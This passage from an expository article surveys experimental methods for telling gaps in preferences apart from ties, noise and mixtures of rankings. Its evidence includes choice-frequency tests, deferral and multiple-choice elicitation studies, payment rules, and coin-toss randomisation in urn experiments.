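| B and B+ share their noise | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

No choice of averages and independent noise can reproduce the gap row. If A+ always beats A and their scores vary independently, then A's highest possible score is no higher than A+'s lowest, so some number a lies between the two ranges. Likewise, some number b lies between the ranges of B and B+. If a is at least b, A+ always scores at least as high as B. If b is larger, B+ always scores higher than A. Either way, at least one improved holiday beats the plain version of the other reliably, rather than half the time.

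A similar result holds when the improved options win almost every time. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, and each improved option beats its plain version in 99% of trials, then at least one of p(A+,B) and p(B+,A) must be 95% or more. An experimenter who finds both close to 50% can reject this kind of noise, even if its spread differs between options.

The four options also rule out a single threshold of noticeable difference, without the second extra that the earlier test needed. A+ leads A and B+ leads B, each by more than the threshold. The leads of A+ over B and of B+ over A have the same sum, which is more than two thresholds, so at least one of them must be noticeable.

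Noise that B and B+ share does imitate the gap. If the agent's opinion of mountain holidays in general rises and falls, the scores of B and B+ move together. B+ always stays ahead of B, while both swing from far above the seaside weeks to far below them. This agent has a complete ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes, so its choices follow a mixture of rankings.

### Why a gap and a mixture look the same

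The previous section matched a gap among three holidays with an even mixture of two rankings, and the match also holds for all four. An agent that uses the ranking A+, A, B+, B half the time and B+, B, A+, A the other half produces exactly the frequencies in the gap row, because the two rankings disagree only on pairs of one seaside and one mountain holiday.

The same holds for the holidaymaker who won't trade rest against adventure. If no two holidays have equal scores for rest or for adventure, her unranked pairs are exactly those where a ranking by rest and a ranking by adventure disagree. Her pairwise frequencies are the same whether she tosses a coin to choose between two unranked holidays or to decide whether rest or adventure matters that day. If she tosses afresh for every question, the two methods produce statistically identical records, so no number of trials on these pairs can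 separate them.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested the triangle inequalities on choices between five items, with 15 trials per pair. Satisfying the inequalities supports the title's claim that the preferences were transitive. But a person with incomplete preferences who guessed when they had none would also satisfy them, so the instability could reflect missing preferences instead of changing ones.

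With six or more options, choice frequencies can reveal some missing preferences. Suppose an agent chooses between packages made from three extras: a boat trip, a massage and a dinner. It prefers one package to another only if the first includes everything in the second and something more, so it does not rank any single extra against the package of the other two. If it tosses a fair coin in each of these three comparisons, it takes the single extra half the time, and the three frequencies add up to 1.5. In a mixture, every ranking would have to put larger packages above the smaller ones they contain. A ranking that puts the boat trip above massage-and-dinner must then put boat-and-dinner above the massage, and boat-and-massage above the dinner. Each ranking can therefore put at most one single extra above the package of the other two, so the frequencies can add up to at most 1. The triangle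 inequalities miss this difference because they fully describe mixtures of strict rankings only up to five options. The test also relies on the coin being fair, since a mixture could explain the agent's choices if it took the single extra a third of the time or less in each comparison.

The timing of choices can also help. Someone whose ranking lasts all day will repeatedly choose mountains over seaside on a day when they prefer mountains, while someone who tosses a coin for each choice will show no such runs. Runs are only weak evidence for a mixture, however, because a person with a gap might settle on the mountains in the morning and stay with that decision.

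### What larger menus add

Offering three holidays at once can separate explanations that offering pairs can't. Suppose A scores 5 for rest and 0 for adventure, B scores 0 and 5, and C, a lakeside week, scores 3 and 3. An agent that ranks one holiday above another only if it scores at least as well on both has no ranking between any two of these. If it picks at random, it will choose C half the time when the alternative is A or B, and a third of the time when all three are available. An agent that ranks by rest half the time and by adventure the other half will also choose C half the time from either pair. But it will never choose C from all three, because C comes second in both rankings.

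Ok and Tserenjigmid use choices from menus of every size in their 2022 criteria for three causes of random choice:

- **Indifference.** The agent has a complete and transitive ranking. From every menu, it sometimes takes each of the best options and never takes any other.
- **Indecisiveness.** The agent's ranking is transitive but may have gaps. From every menu, it sometimes takes each option that no other option on the menu beats, and never takes any other.
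- **Experimentation.** The agent has a complete and transitive ranking but sometimes tries something worse. Its most frequent choices are always among the best, and it never takes a worse option more often than a better one. If it takes one option more often than another from every menu where the other has any chance, it must rank that option higher.

The alternation between rest and adventure fails the criterion for indecisiveness because the agent never takes C from the full menu, even though nothing beats it. The gap between B and the two seaside weeks meets this criterion if the agent, choosing from all three, sometimes takes A+, sometimes takes B and never takes A. The gap fails the other two criteria because under both, an even split in a pair counts as a tie, and B can't be tied with both A and A+. A true cycle fails the criteria for indifference and indecisiveness because whichever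 holiday the agent takes from the full menu, another always beats it in a pair.

Passing a criterion is much less informative than failing it. The criteria for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on whether the agent ever chooses an option, so an agent that chooses every option at least once from every menu passes both. A Bradley–Terry agent does this, so it counts as indifferent between all its options even though it ranks them strictly. It also passes the criterion for experimentation, which recovers the correct ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore describe all three criteria as necessary but not sufficient.

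Occasional slips cause the same problem. If the agent with the gap takes A over A+ once in 50 trials, it has taken both options in every pair, and the evidence of the gap disappears. In their 2023 paper, Ok and Tserenjigmid disregard an option if the agent takes it less than λ times as often as its most frequent choice from the menu. With λ = 0.1, this removes any option that the agent takes in fewer than about 9% of trials in a pair. They check whether the choices fit a transitive ranking, possibly with gaps, at every value of λ, and don't defend any particular one. With one slip in 50, the agent's choices still fit a ranking with a gap at every λ above about 0.02.

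Their measure treats gaps as compatible with rationality, but not every mixture. They describe a politician who, each time an issue comes up, acts as a committed Republican or a committed socialist with equal probability. A random utility model fits this behaviour perfectly, yet they think most people would call the politician inconsistent. But when the data include only pairwise choices, their measure must give a gap and a mixture the same rating if the choice frequencies are the same.

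### How many trials, and under what conditions

An experimenter can tell a gap from a tie in clear cases with few trials. Suppose the agent is offered A+ and B 20 times. If it has a gap and chooses by a fair coin flip, it takes A+ at most 15 times with probability 99.4%. If A and B are tied and the agent mistakenly takes B 5% of the time, it takes A+ at least 16 times with probability 99.7%.

Intermediate frequencies need many more. The holidaymaker whose weights on rest and adventure varied evenly between 0 and 1 took A+ over B 60% of the time, so an experimenter would want to distinguish 0.6 from 0.5. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula for the number of trials is

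n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

With Tversky's 20 trials per pair, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 13%. Testing all four pairings of a seaside week with a mountain week at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in up to 20% of experiments. Dividing the significance level by four limits this to 5%, but raises the number of trials needed to about 276 per pair.

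These figures are for showing that a frequency differs from 0.5. To find evidence for a gap, the experimenter must instead show that the frequency stays close to 0.5 after sweetening, and failing to find a difference doesn't show this. Showing that a true frequency of 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, again with an 80% chance of success, takes about 215 trials. Pairs where the agent's choice should be certain need fewer. If the agent takes A+ over A in all of 60 trials, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its slip rate is below 5%. The whole four-option test then takes about 980 trials.

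This is demanding for people but possible. Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 students make 818 choices each, in a replication of Tversky's experiment that did not select participants for their cycles. The gambles came in three sets of five, with 20 trials for each pair. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. To check the test's power, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 patterns of frequencies chosen at random from outside the mixture model, and the test rejected the model for 76.6% of them. That figure averages over departures of every size, so the test could still miss many small ones.

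The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it adds little new information. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.05, 194 trials give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Regenwetter and colleagues tried to prevent this dependence by mixing in other gambles. Among trials from the same set, they also never repeated a pair within five trials or a gamble in consecutive trials. A language model can answer each question in a new conversation, so that it has no memory of earlier answers, but at a temperature of zero, more repetitions are of little use.

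Each pair should appear equally often in both orders. Averaging over the two orders can hide a habit of choosing by position, so the experimenter should first check whether sweetening an option changes how often the agent chooses it in either order.

The experimenter should use sweeteners of several sizes and check each one by offering the improved option against the original, since the agent may not care about boat trips. If there is a preferential gap between the seaside and the mountains, the agent will quickly choose the improved seaside week over the plain one more often as the sweetener grows, but it won't choose it over the mountains more often until the improvement is large enough to close the gap. Worsened versions of the seaside week can locate the other edge of the gap in the same way.

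## Experiments that let people decline, defer or choose several options

An agent that tosses a coin between two holidays gives the same answers whether the holidays are tied or unranked. An experimenter can learn more by allowing other answers, such as "either of these" or "I'm not choosing yet". Eliaz and Ok (2006) supplied much of the theory for this by working out which options a person with gaps in her preferences would be willing to take from menus of different sizes.

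### A weaker test of consistency

An agent's choice set c(S) contains every option she would be willing to take from menu S. Economists usually test these sets against the weak axiom of revealed preference. If x and y are both in S, and she would take x from S and y from some menu that also contains x, the axiom requires her to be willing to take y from S too. An agent who satisfies the axiom on every menu chooses as if she had a complete and transitive ranking and took the best options available.

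The axiom treats taking y when x is available as a sign that y is at least as good as x. If the agent's preferences have gaps, taking y shows only that y isn't worse than x. Eliaz and Ok's weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority therefore requires less. It requires y to be in c(S) only when, for every option in c(S), she would take y from some menu containing that option. An agent who satisfies this axiom may have gaps in her preferences, but her strict preferences are transitive, and she is willing to take any option that nothing else on the menu beats.

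The table shows what two agents would be willing to take from menus of the seaside week (A), the same week with a boat trip (A+) and the mountain week (B).

| Menu | Tie between A and B | Gap between B and both seaside weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The agent with the gap breaks the standard axiom on the full menu. She is willing to take B from that menu, and to take A when B is the only alternative, so the axiom requires her to be willing to take A from the full menu too. She isn't, because she prefers A+ to A. The weaker axiom allows this, since she never takes A when A+ is available.

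Tied options can replace each other on any menu. Replacing A with B in the first row gives the third row, where only the agent with the tie still insists on A+.

The weaker axiom still rules out cycles, because it forbids choosing an option that another on the menu beats, and in a cycle each option loses to another.

This test only works if the agent ranks some third option differently against A and against B. Otherwise her choices look the same as if A and B were tied, even if she has no ranking between them. Eliaz and Ok rule out such cases by assuming a condition called regularity. The test is also difficult in practice because a person who takes B from the full menu reveals only one of the options she is willing to choose, and the experimenter still doesn't know whether she would have been just as willing to take A+.

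### Paying to put off a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, looked for missing preferences by letting people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash. As Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, a subject could commit to the lottery or the cash at once and receive a small fixed bonus with it, or forgo the bonus and choose between them a week later. The experimenters then picked one of her decisions at random and paid her according to it.

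This design includes a small-improvement test. A subject with either a tie or a strict preference should commit to an option and collect a bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted a preference as missing when a subject turned down both bonuses to keep her options open. They concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. The usual finding that people are averse to risk still held after allowing for missing preferences.

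But a person with no gaps in her preferences may also pay to wait if she expects to change her mind. Suppose the cash is £10, and she thinks that next week the lottery will seem worth either £8 or £12 to her, with equal probability. Today she values both at £10. If she waits, she will take the cash in the first case and the lottery in the second, so waiting is worth £11 on average. She should therefore turn down any bonus below £1 for choosing today, although she can rank the options both today and next week.

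Shortening the delay makes this explanation less likely. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports a later experiment with lotteries, in which people could answer "I'm not choosing now" to any of 75 questions. If the experimenters drew a deferred question for payment, the subject had to choose at the end of the session and pay 0.5 euros or pounds.

### Are people more consistent when they may defer?

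Costa-Gomes and colleagues used a similar button to compare two groups of participants at the University of St Andrews. They took five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, and showed participants all 26 menus of two or more headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now" instead.

At the end, each person had to make a final choice from one menu drawn at random. One person in four then received the headset and paid for any deferral or change of mind. Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In 2013–14, participants started with £7, deferring cost £1, and switching to a different headset cost £4. They could try the headsets before the final choice. In 2018, participants started with £8, deferring cost 50p, and switching cost £6. Nobody received new information before the final choice that year.

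About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on about 12 menus each. Of those who could defer, 71% (109 of 154) made choices with no reversals or cycles, compared with 57% (73 of 128) of those who had to choose. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are pooled (p = 0.018), but not in either experiment alone.

Part of this difference arises because someone who defers makes fewer choices and so has fewer chances to contradict herself. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random, but only from the menus where the real participants had made a choice. On average, 9.8% of these simulated people were consistent. Almost no random choosers would be consistent across all 26 menus, which everyone in the forced group had to choose from. Subtracting these baselines leaves 60.9% for the group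 that could defer and 57.0% for the forced group, which reduces the advantage from 14 percentage points to 4. A third experiment, with 15 pairs of lotteries, found no significant overall difference between the groups. The evidence that people become more consistent when they may defer is therefore fairly weak.

A comparison within the forced group is more informative, because everyone in it chose from every menu. All participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they generally find decisions. Among the forced choosers, 70% of the least indecisive third were consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. In the group that could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%. We would expect this pattern if forced choices between unranked headsets caused many of the inconsistencies, though indecisive people might also just make more mistakes.

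Forced choosers' odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while the other group's did not clearly change. Leaving out everyone's first five decisions reduced the 14-point difference to 8 points. Some participants may have been working out their preferences during the session, which would have closed some of the gaps in those preferences.

Deferrals can also indicate which options a person hasn't ranked against each other. Costa-Gomes and colleagues fitted a model of "dominant choice", in which a person takes an option only if she ranks it at least as high as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. One participant chose headset v from a menu with w and y, and headset z from another menu with the same two, but deferred when v and z appeared together. Under the model, this implies that the participant had no ranking between v and z.

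Dominant choice fitted better than a complete ranking for 81% of the 54 people who deferred at least once, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly. However, this comparison favours dominant choice because a complete ranking can never predict a deferral, so every deferral counts as a mistake against it, whatever the reason.

### What else makes people defer

A person may defer because nothing on the menu is good enough, or because there is too much to compare. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, gives a model for each of these causes and one for gaps:

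- **Indecisiveness.** The agent follows the rule of dominant choice. She defers when no option is at least as good as all the others.
- **Undesirability.** She has a complete ranking and a fixed threshold. She defers when even the best option on the menu doesn't exceed it.
- **Overload.** She has a complete ranking, but each menu has a level of complexity, which never falls when options are added. She defers when it exceeds a limit.

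In all three models, the agent takes her most preferred options whenever she doesn't defer. Her choices therefore satisfy the standard axiom whatever makes her defer, so the experimenter can't tell the cause from their consistency. The experimenter has to look at how deferral changes when options are added or removed.

Suppose an agent defers when offered a choice between the seaside week (A) and the mountain week (B). We next offer A alone, and then a choice among A, B and a third holiday, D, which has more rest and more adventure than either.

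| Cause of the deferral | A alone | A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking between A and B | takes A | takes D |
| Neither is good enough | defers | takes D, if it is good enough |
| Too much to compare | takes A | defers |

The additional menus separate all three causes. If she deferred because of a gap, removing B leaves nothing to compare A with, and adding D gives her an option better than both. This also lets Gerasimou tell ties from gaps without the regularity condition that Eliaz and Ok need. Given a menu of just two options, an agent who follows dominant choice is willing to take either one if they are tied, but defers if the two are unranked.

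The clearly better option is essential. Suppose an agent takes A+ over A and the improved mountain week, B+, over B, and defers on every other menu of two or more options. A missing preference between seaside and mountains would produce this pattern, but so would a complete ranking if the agent found every menu except those two pairs too complex.

The test for overload can fail even with D on the menu. Gerasimou concedes that someone facing a complex menu may still notice an option that stands out. An overloaded person who notices D and takes it would look like someone with a gap in their preferences.

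The headset experiments remove one of these causes, because everyone eventually had to choose from the drawn menu and so couldn't avoid a bad headset by deferring. But the first experiment also included menus with only one headset, and 58 people in the group that could defer did so on at least one of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 from the analysis and kept the other 86, because a missing preference between headsets can't explain deferring when there is only one. They report that the main results are stronger with the 58 included. Still, about 40% of the 144 people sometimes deferred for a reason unrelated to comparing headsets. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so there was no way to identify such people in it.

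One possible reason is that deferring was a cheap way to avoid effort. In the second experiment, a deferral cost 50p only if the computer drew that menu (probability 1/26) and the person was among the winners (probability 1/4), so the expected cost was about half a penny. A bored participant might well pay that to avoid comparing five headsets. Across both experiments, eight people deferred on every menu or on all but one or two.

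Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether people deferred more on large menus, as overload would predict, and found practically no effect. The odds of deferring were 3% lower with five headsets than with two, well within the margin of error. This is evidence against a simple limit on menu size, but not against gaps in preferences, which can make deferral either more or less common as menus grow. Someone with one favourite and no ranking among the other four would defer on six of the ten pairs but choose the favourite from the full set. Someone who couldn't rank their top two headsets against each other, but could rank all the rest, would defer on one pair in ten and also on the full set.

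The evidence on information is less convincing. In the first experiment people could try out the headsets, and in the second waiting brought no new information, but they deferred about as often in both. However, deferring cost half as much in the second experiment, and switching headsets cost more. Both changes made deferral more attractive, so they could have offset any drop in deferral caused by the lack of information.

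These experiments also cannot rule out that a person who defers has a complete ranking that changes from one moment to the next. In the second experiment, deferring would cost her 50p if her menu was drawn and she won. If she might later want a different headset enough to pay £6 for it, deferring would be cheaper on average than choosing now, provided the chance of that change was more than one in twelve. So deferral, like repeated choices between pairs, can result from several complete rankings as well as from a missing preference.

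### Naming several options

Deferral provides no evidence of ties, so some researchers have let people express them directly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) considers letting people report indifference and conflict as separate answers. It argues that a forced comparison gives a choice made while indifferent or conflicted the same weight as a decisive judgement. The simplest way to collect the two answers would be to add a button for each, but people would then have no reason to use the buttons carefully.

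In the paper with the example of the trees and the playground, Gerasimou attached rewards to such answers. He showed 138 people all 50 menus of two, three or four options that can be made from six pairs of £10 gift cards. On each menu, they had to tick at least one pair but could tick more. At the end, one menu was drawn at random for each person, and she received a pair of cards from it. If she had ticked some but not all of the pairs on that menu, she made a final choice from it. She kept her £2.40 of starting money if she chose a pair she had ticked, and only £1.20 if she chose another. If she had ticked every pair, the experimenter chose one for her at random and she kept the £2.40.

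Participants who preferred one pair had a reason not to tick everything, because they might then receive a worse one. Those who were indifferent neither gained nor lost by ticking everything. On menus of two, participants ticked both pairs 16% of the time.

Gerasimou counted how many of each person's 50 answers he would have to discard for a complete ranking to explain the rest. The share of people whose choices a complete ranking explains depends heavily on how many discarded answers one allows.

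| Answers discarded, out of 50 | Share of people who fit a complete ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| Up to 5 | 34% |
| Up to 10 | 50% |
| Up to 15 | 72% |

Random choosers are very unlikely to meet even the loosest standard, since none of 10,000 simulated ones needed fewer than 25 discards. Of the 100 people who met it, 83 had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking, and the average across all 100 was 3.3 ties among the 15 possible comparisons. A study that assumed only strict preferences would have got the tied comparisons wrong.

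Some of these apparent ties could be missing preferences. A person who had no ranking between two of the three pairs of cards on a menu had good reason to tick both, because she could do so without penalty and decide later. People who ticked more options also tended to be less consistent, which is easier to explain if some of them were unsure than if all of them were indifferent. As Eliaz and Ok's theory implies, only the pattern of choices across menus could show which comparisons were ties.

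Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, addressed a different weakness, which was that people had no positive reason to tick every tied option. He paid them a small bonus for each additional option they ticked. On a menu of two, ticking both options earned one cent and ticking only one earned half a cent. The computer then picked one of the ticked options at random.

With the bonus, a person should tick every option that is tied for best but might also tick one that is slightly worse, while without it she might leave out some of the tied options. Bouacida asked about every menu both ways. If the two answers agree, they contain exactly the options she considers best. If she ticks the same options and more with the bonus, her best options are those she ticked without it, plus possibly some or all of the ones she added.

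His 214 participants chose between four paid tasks: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying and a memory exercise. The method fully recovered the sets of best options for 18% of participants and set limits on them for another 40%. Over half the answers contained more than one task. Only 15% of people always named a single task when there was no bonus for naming more. Ties were less common when people had more information about the tasks beforehand, but they remained widespread even among people who had practised all four. Some participants may also have liked leaving the decision to chance, a preference that other experiments measure by charging for randomisation.

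Among people whose best options Bouacida could recover fully, 97% satisfied the standard axiom. In the whole sample, the answers given with the bonus satisfied it in 40% of cases, compared with 57% when people had to name exactly one task. The lower rate doesn't mean that people were less consistent when they could name several tasks, because the axiom is then harder to satisfy by chance. With four tasks, someone answering at random would satisfy it about once in 350,000 attempts when naming any number per menu, compared with about once in 860 when naming one.

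Models that allowed for gaps, or for differences too small to notice, explained hardly any more of Bouacida's data than complete preferences did. A model with one complete ranking, in which the menu affects which options a person will accept, explained 96% of the answers. This is evidence against gaps in this setting, but the experiment wasn't well suited to finding them, because no task was a sweetened version of another and participants couldn't defer. A gap between two tasks could show up only if a person happened to rank a third task against one of them but not the other.

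*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) combines choosing several options with deferring. In one treatment, people had to tick at least one option on every menu. In the other, they could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost, so they could tick both options when the two were tied and defer when they had no ranking between them.

The answers of about 55% of people fitted one of three models well. A complete ranking best explained the answers of 33% of people, and one of two models of incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. Most of the recovered preferences included ties. Many of the incomplete ones contained both ties and gaps, in the patterns the theory predicts. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical record of the distinction between ties and gaps.

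These results are the most direct evidence of gaps from this kind of experiment, because the same person could report a tie in one comparison and a gap in another. But the true share of people with gaps could be higher or lower than 22%. Some of the remaining 45%, whom no model fitted well, may have had gaps and also made many mistakes, while some of the 22% may have deferred for other reasons. Including single-option menus, and menus where one option is clearly better than the rest, would help identify people who deferred because of effort or overload.

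## Experiments that use payment rules and randomisation

Someone who says that she can't rank two options must still receive something, and the rule that decides what she gets can affect whether she says it. If the experimenter tosses a coin between the seaside week and the mountain week whenever someone says she can't rank them, people who can rank them but enjoy surprises may say the same. If saying so costs money, as it did in the deferral experiments, people who really can't rank the two may name one to avoid the charge.

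*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes earlier experiments that let people express indecision. In the 1980s, Cohen, Jaffray and Said offered the answer "I do not know" and chose for anyone who gave it. About 10% of people showed indecision. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) let people say they were unsure, but also made them state the choices that would determine their pay. Saying "unsure" therefore had no consequences, and 87% of people said it at least once. The tasks also differed, so the payment rule may not account for the whole difference.

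### Paying people by their estimated preferences

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to give participants no incentive to choose or avoid the answer "I don't know". They recruited 639 people online and asked them about gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants compared each of these two gambles with a list of 25. They could rank either gamble above the other, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

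Nielsen and Rigotti used these answers to estimate each participant's preferences, then paid her according to what the estimate implied about a choice she had not faced, so no answer directly determined which gamble she received. They ignored any question she answered with "I don't know". A participant with a preference or a tie therefore had a reason to report it, while one with neither could answer "I don't know" to keep the question from distorting the estimate.

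Of the participants, 39% said "I don't know" at least once. That answer came up in 2.1% of comparisons with the first reference gamble and 3.3% of those with the second. Participants who used it did so about three times in 50 questions. In a separate group that knew the exact probabilities, 37% also used it, so uncertainty about the dictionary was not the main cause. Most of these missing preferences seem to have been about how much risk to accept.

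Participants used the answers for ties and gaps differently. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Another group of 200 people compared two gambles that each paid $14 if the word was not a verb and an undisclosed amount if it was. Of these, 36% said they didn't know. Gambles that participants couldn't rank also differed more in their payoffs than gambles they ranked the same, as we would expect if gaps arise from large trade-offs.

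Another check is less informative because it doesn't distinguish gaps from ties. If a participant can't rank a gamble against the reference, she shouldn't prefer the reference to an improved gamble that pays more than the first in both cases. When participants expressed a strict preference between the improved gamble and the reference, they chose the improved gamble 87% of the time. The figure was similar, at 89%, when the original two were tied. A small-improvement test would count how often the improved gamble was still unranked, but these percentages exclude those answers.

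The payment rule has weaknesses too. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object in *Difficult Decisions* that it doesn't guarantee that honest answers pay best, and that a participant who would most like a coin toss has no way to make the estimate reflect that. Most participants also knew little about how the estimate worked. When Nielsen and Rigotti explained one version of it to everyone in another group, 31% used "I don't know", compared with 41% of those who could choose whether to read the explanation (p = 0.07).

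### What forced answers add

The same participants also answered all 50 questions without the options for ties and gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti paid them for this part in the usual way, with the gamble they had chosen in a randomly drawn question. Forced choices violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences in the free task. The rate in the free task rises to 3.3% if it includes violations that involve a reported tie. Much of the difference therefore depends on whether one counts those violations.

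In the forced task, 29% of the violations of transitivity involve a comparison that the participant had called tied or unranked in the free task, as do 22% of the transitive cases. If cases with such a comparison had produced violations only as often as the others did, there would have been about 9% fewer violations. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that ties and gaps explain about a third of the violations, but they base this on the 29% without comparing it with the 22%.

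Their much larger estimate of incompleteness comes from reversals. They say that a participant "indirectly" reveals a gap in her preferences if she reports a strict preference in the free task and makes the opposite choice in the forced one. This happened in 14% of the comparisons where participants had reported a strict preference, and 95% of participants did it at least once. Including those who said "I don't know" brings the total to 98% of participants.

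A complete ranking with some noise could produce almost the same figure. Each participant reported about 45 strict preferences between different gambles. Even if she reversed each one with a probability of 6.5%, less than half the observed rate, she would have a 95% chance of at least one reversal. Participants did make mistakes of this sort. When one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, they failed to rank it higher 11% of the time.

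In support of their reading, Nielsen and Rigotti found that the questions with the most reversals were also those where other people most often said "I don't know" (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles). This shows that both responses are more common when the comparison is difficult. But options of nearly equal value are also difficult to compare, and a random utility model predicts that reversals will be most common there. They acknowledge that their data can't separate reversals caused by gaps from random variation in choice. The 39% is therefore much better evidence of gaps than the 98%.

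### Why a coin toss isn't proof of a gap

Some people vary their choices on purpose. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found in 2017 that 70% of participants gave different answers when asked the same question several times. Halevy and colleagues describe this as support for deliberate randomisation, and note that answers changed more often on hard questions. In a later study, Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise in each row of a list of choices. Between 50% and 75% did so in a way that fits imprecise preferences.

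Repeated choices can't distinguish a missing preference from rankings that vary from question to question, but an openly offered coin toss can help. Someone who draws a new ranking for each question still prefers one option when she answers, unless that ranking ties the two. She then has no reason to accept a toss that may give her the other option, unless she values the toss itself.

Ties are therefore one rival explanation. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) tests it by showing people the same menus repeatedly and checking whether their choices fit a complete ranking with ties. Other possible explanations are that people enjoy gambling or misunderstand how the experiment produces its random outcomes.

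Hedging is a more serious rival explanation, because it can make a coin toss between two options better than either one. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 40% and 60% of them are red. One bet wins if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and another wins if it is black. She values each bet by its worst case, which is a 40% chance of winning. A coin toss between the bets wins half the time whatever the mix of balls, so she strictly prefers the toss to either bet, even though her preferences are complete and the two bets are tied.

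Economists call preferences of this kind convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, then so is any random mix of the two. Agranov and Ortoleva suggested that either convex preferences or gaps could explain their later results. They also pointed out that the two may be connected, because a cautious way of choosing between unranked options can produce complete, convex preferences.

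If people usually randomised to hedge, those who dislike unknown odds should be especially willing to toss a coin. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this and found no positive association between disliking unknown odds and choosing to randomise. Some participants who disliked unknown odds seemed to dislike randomising as well. This makes hedging less likely as a general explanation, though some people may still randomise for that reason.

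### A known urn and an unknown one

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for a pattern in when participants chose a coin toss that many models of complete preferences can't produce. An earlier version, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), describes the basic task in detail. Participants chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls and won €15 if a ball of their colour came out. A colleague had filled one urn in proportions known only to him. The other had a known composition, which changed in steps of five balls over 21 questions, from certain success to certain failure. In each question, participants could also choose "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a coin toss decided between them.

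The known urn improves slightly from one question to the next. If the two urns are tied in one question, five more winning balls should make the known urn the preferred choice. Someone who asks for the coin toss in several questions is therefore not just reporting a tie.

Ruling out hedging as well requires certainty independence, the assumption that mixing each of two options with the same known chance of winning never changes which is better. Suppose the unknown urn is worth the same to the agent as a known chance v, and the other urn wins with a known chance p. Certainty independence then makes a coin toss between the urns worth (v + p)/2. This is less than the larger of v and p, so the toss is worse than one of the urns unless p equals v, which can happen in only one question.

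The cautious agent in the hedging example satisfies this assumption. She gains from mixing bets on red and black because one wins when the other loses, but a known chance doesn't offset an unknown one in this way. But an agent with a gap could choose the toss many times. If she thinks the unknown urn's chance of winning is between 33% and 47%, she may have no ranking when the known chance is 35%, 40% or 45%.

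About half the participants chose the toss more than once. In the 2015 version, 17 of 35 (48%) did, most of them in consecutive questions. Cettolin and Riedl had left out 20 of the original 55 participants for making clearly inferior choices at the ends of the list, such as taking the unknown urn over a certain win. The results were similar with everyone included, but so many inferior choices suggest that some people found the task confusing.

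The pattern could also come from mistakes, or from differences too small to notice. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50 for a new group. The known urn still changed in steps of five balls, so anyone who couldn't tell whether one more step mattered should again have chosen the toss several times. But 90% of this group chose it at most once. They ruled out regret about choosing the wrong option for the same reason, since it should also have affected both groups.

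This is good evidence against a single threshold of noticeable difference, but it doesn't rule out a wider threshold for dissimilar options, such as a known urn and an unknown one.

In another experiment, the unknown urn paid €20 instead of €15, and the known urn's prize stayed the same. Participants then asked for tosses at higher known chances, as a model with gaps predicts. This shows that they responded sensibly to the prize, but hedgers would have done the same, because a larger prize makes the unknown urn more valuable to them too.

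In some models of complete preferences, which drop certainty independence, an agent can gain from mixing known and unknown chances. The 2019 paper therefore added a task to identify people who wanted the toss for its own sake. Halevy and colleagues describe the task as measuring how much people would pay to randomise. An agent with complete preferences who repeatedly chooses the toss should be willing to pay something for it, but an agent who uses it only because she can't decide need not be.

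Among the people who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences and about a third as if they liked randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. So only about a quarter of all participants gave answers that pointed specifically to gaps.

### Limits on what complete preferences allow

Halevy and colleagues didn't assume certainty independence. They worked out which answers someone with complete preferences could give, even if she liked to hedge, and counted the answers that fell outside that range.

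Their 218 participants, students at the University of Toronto, completed 12 rounds. Each round showed two shapes, and a bet on the left or right shape could win 30 Canadian dollars if that shape was larger. Since everyone would rather bet on the larger shape, differences in taste played no role, and participants could be unsure only about which shape was larger.

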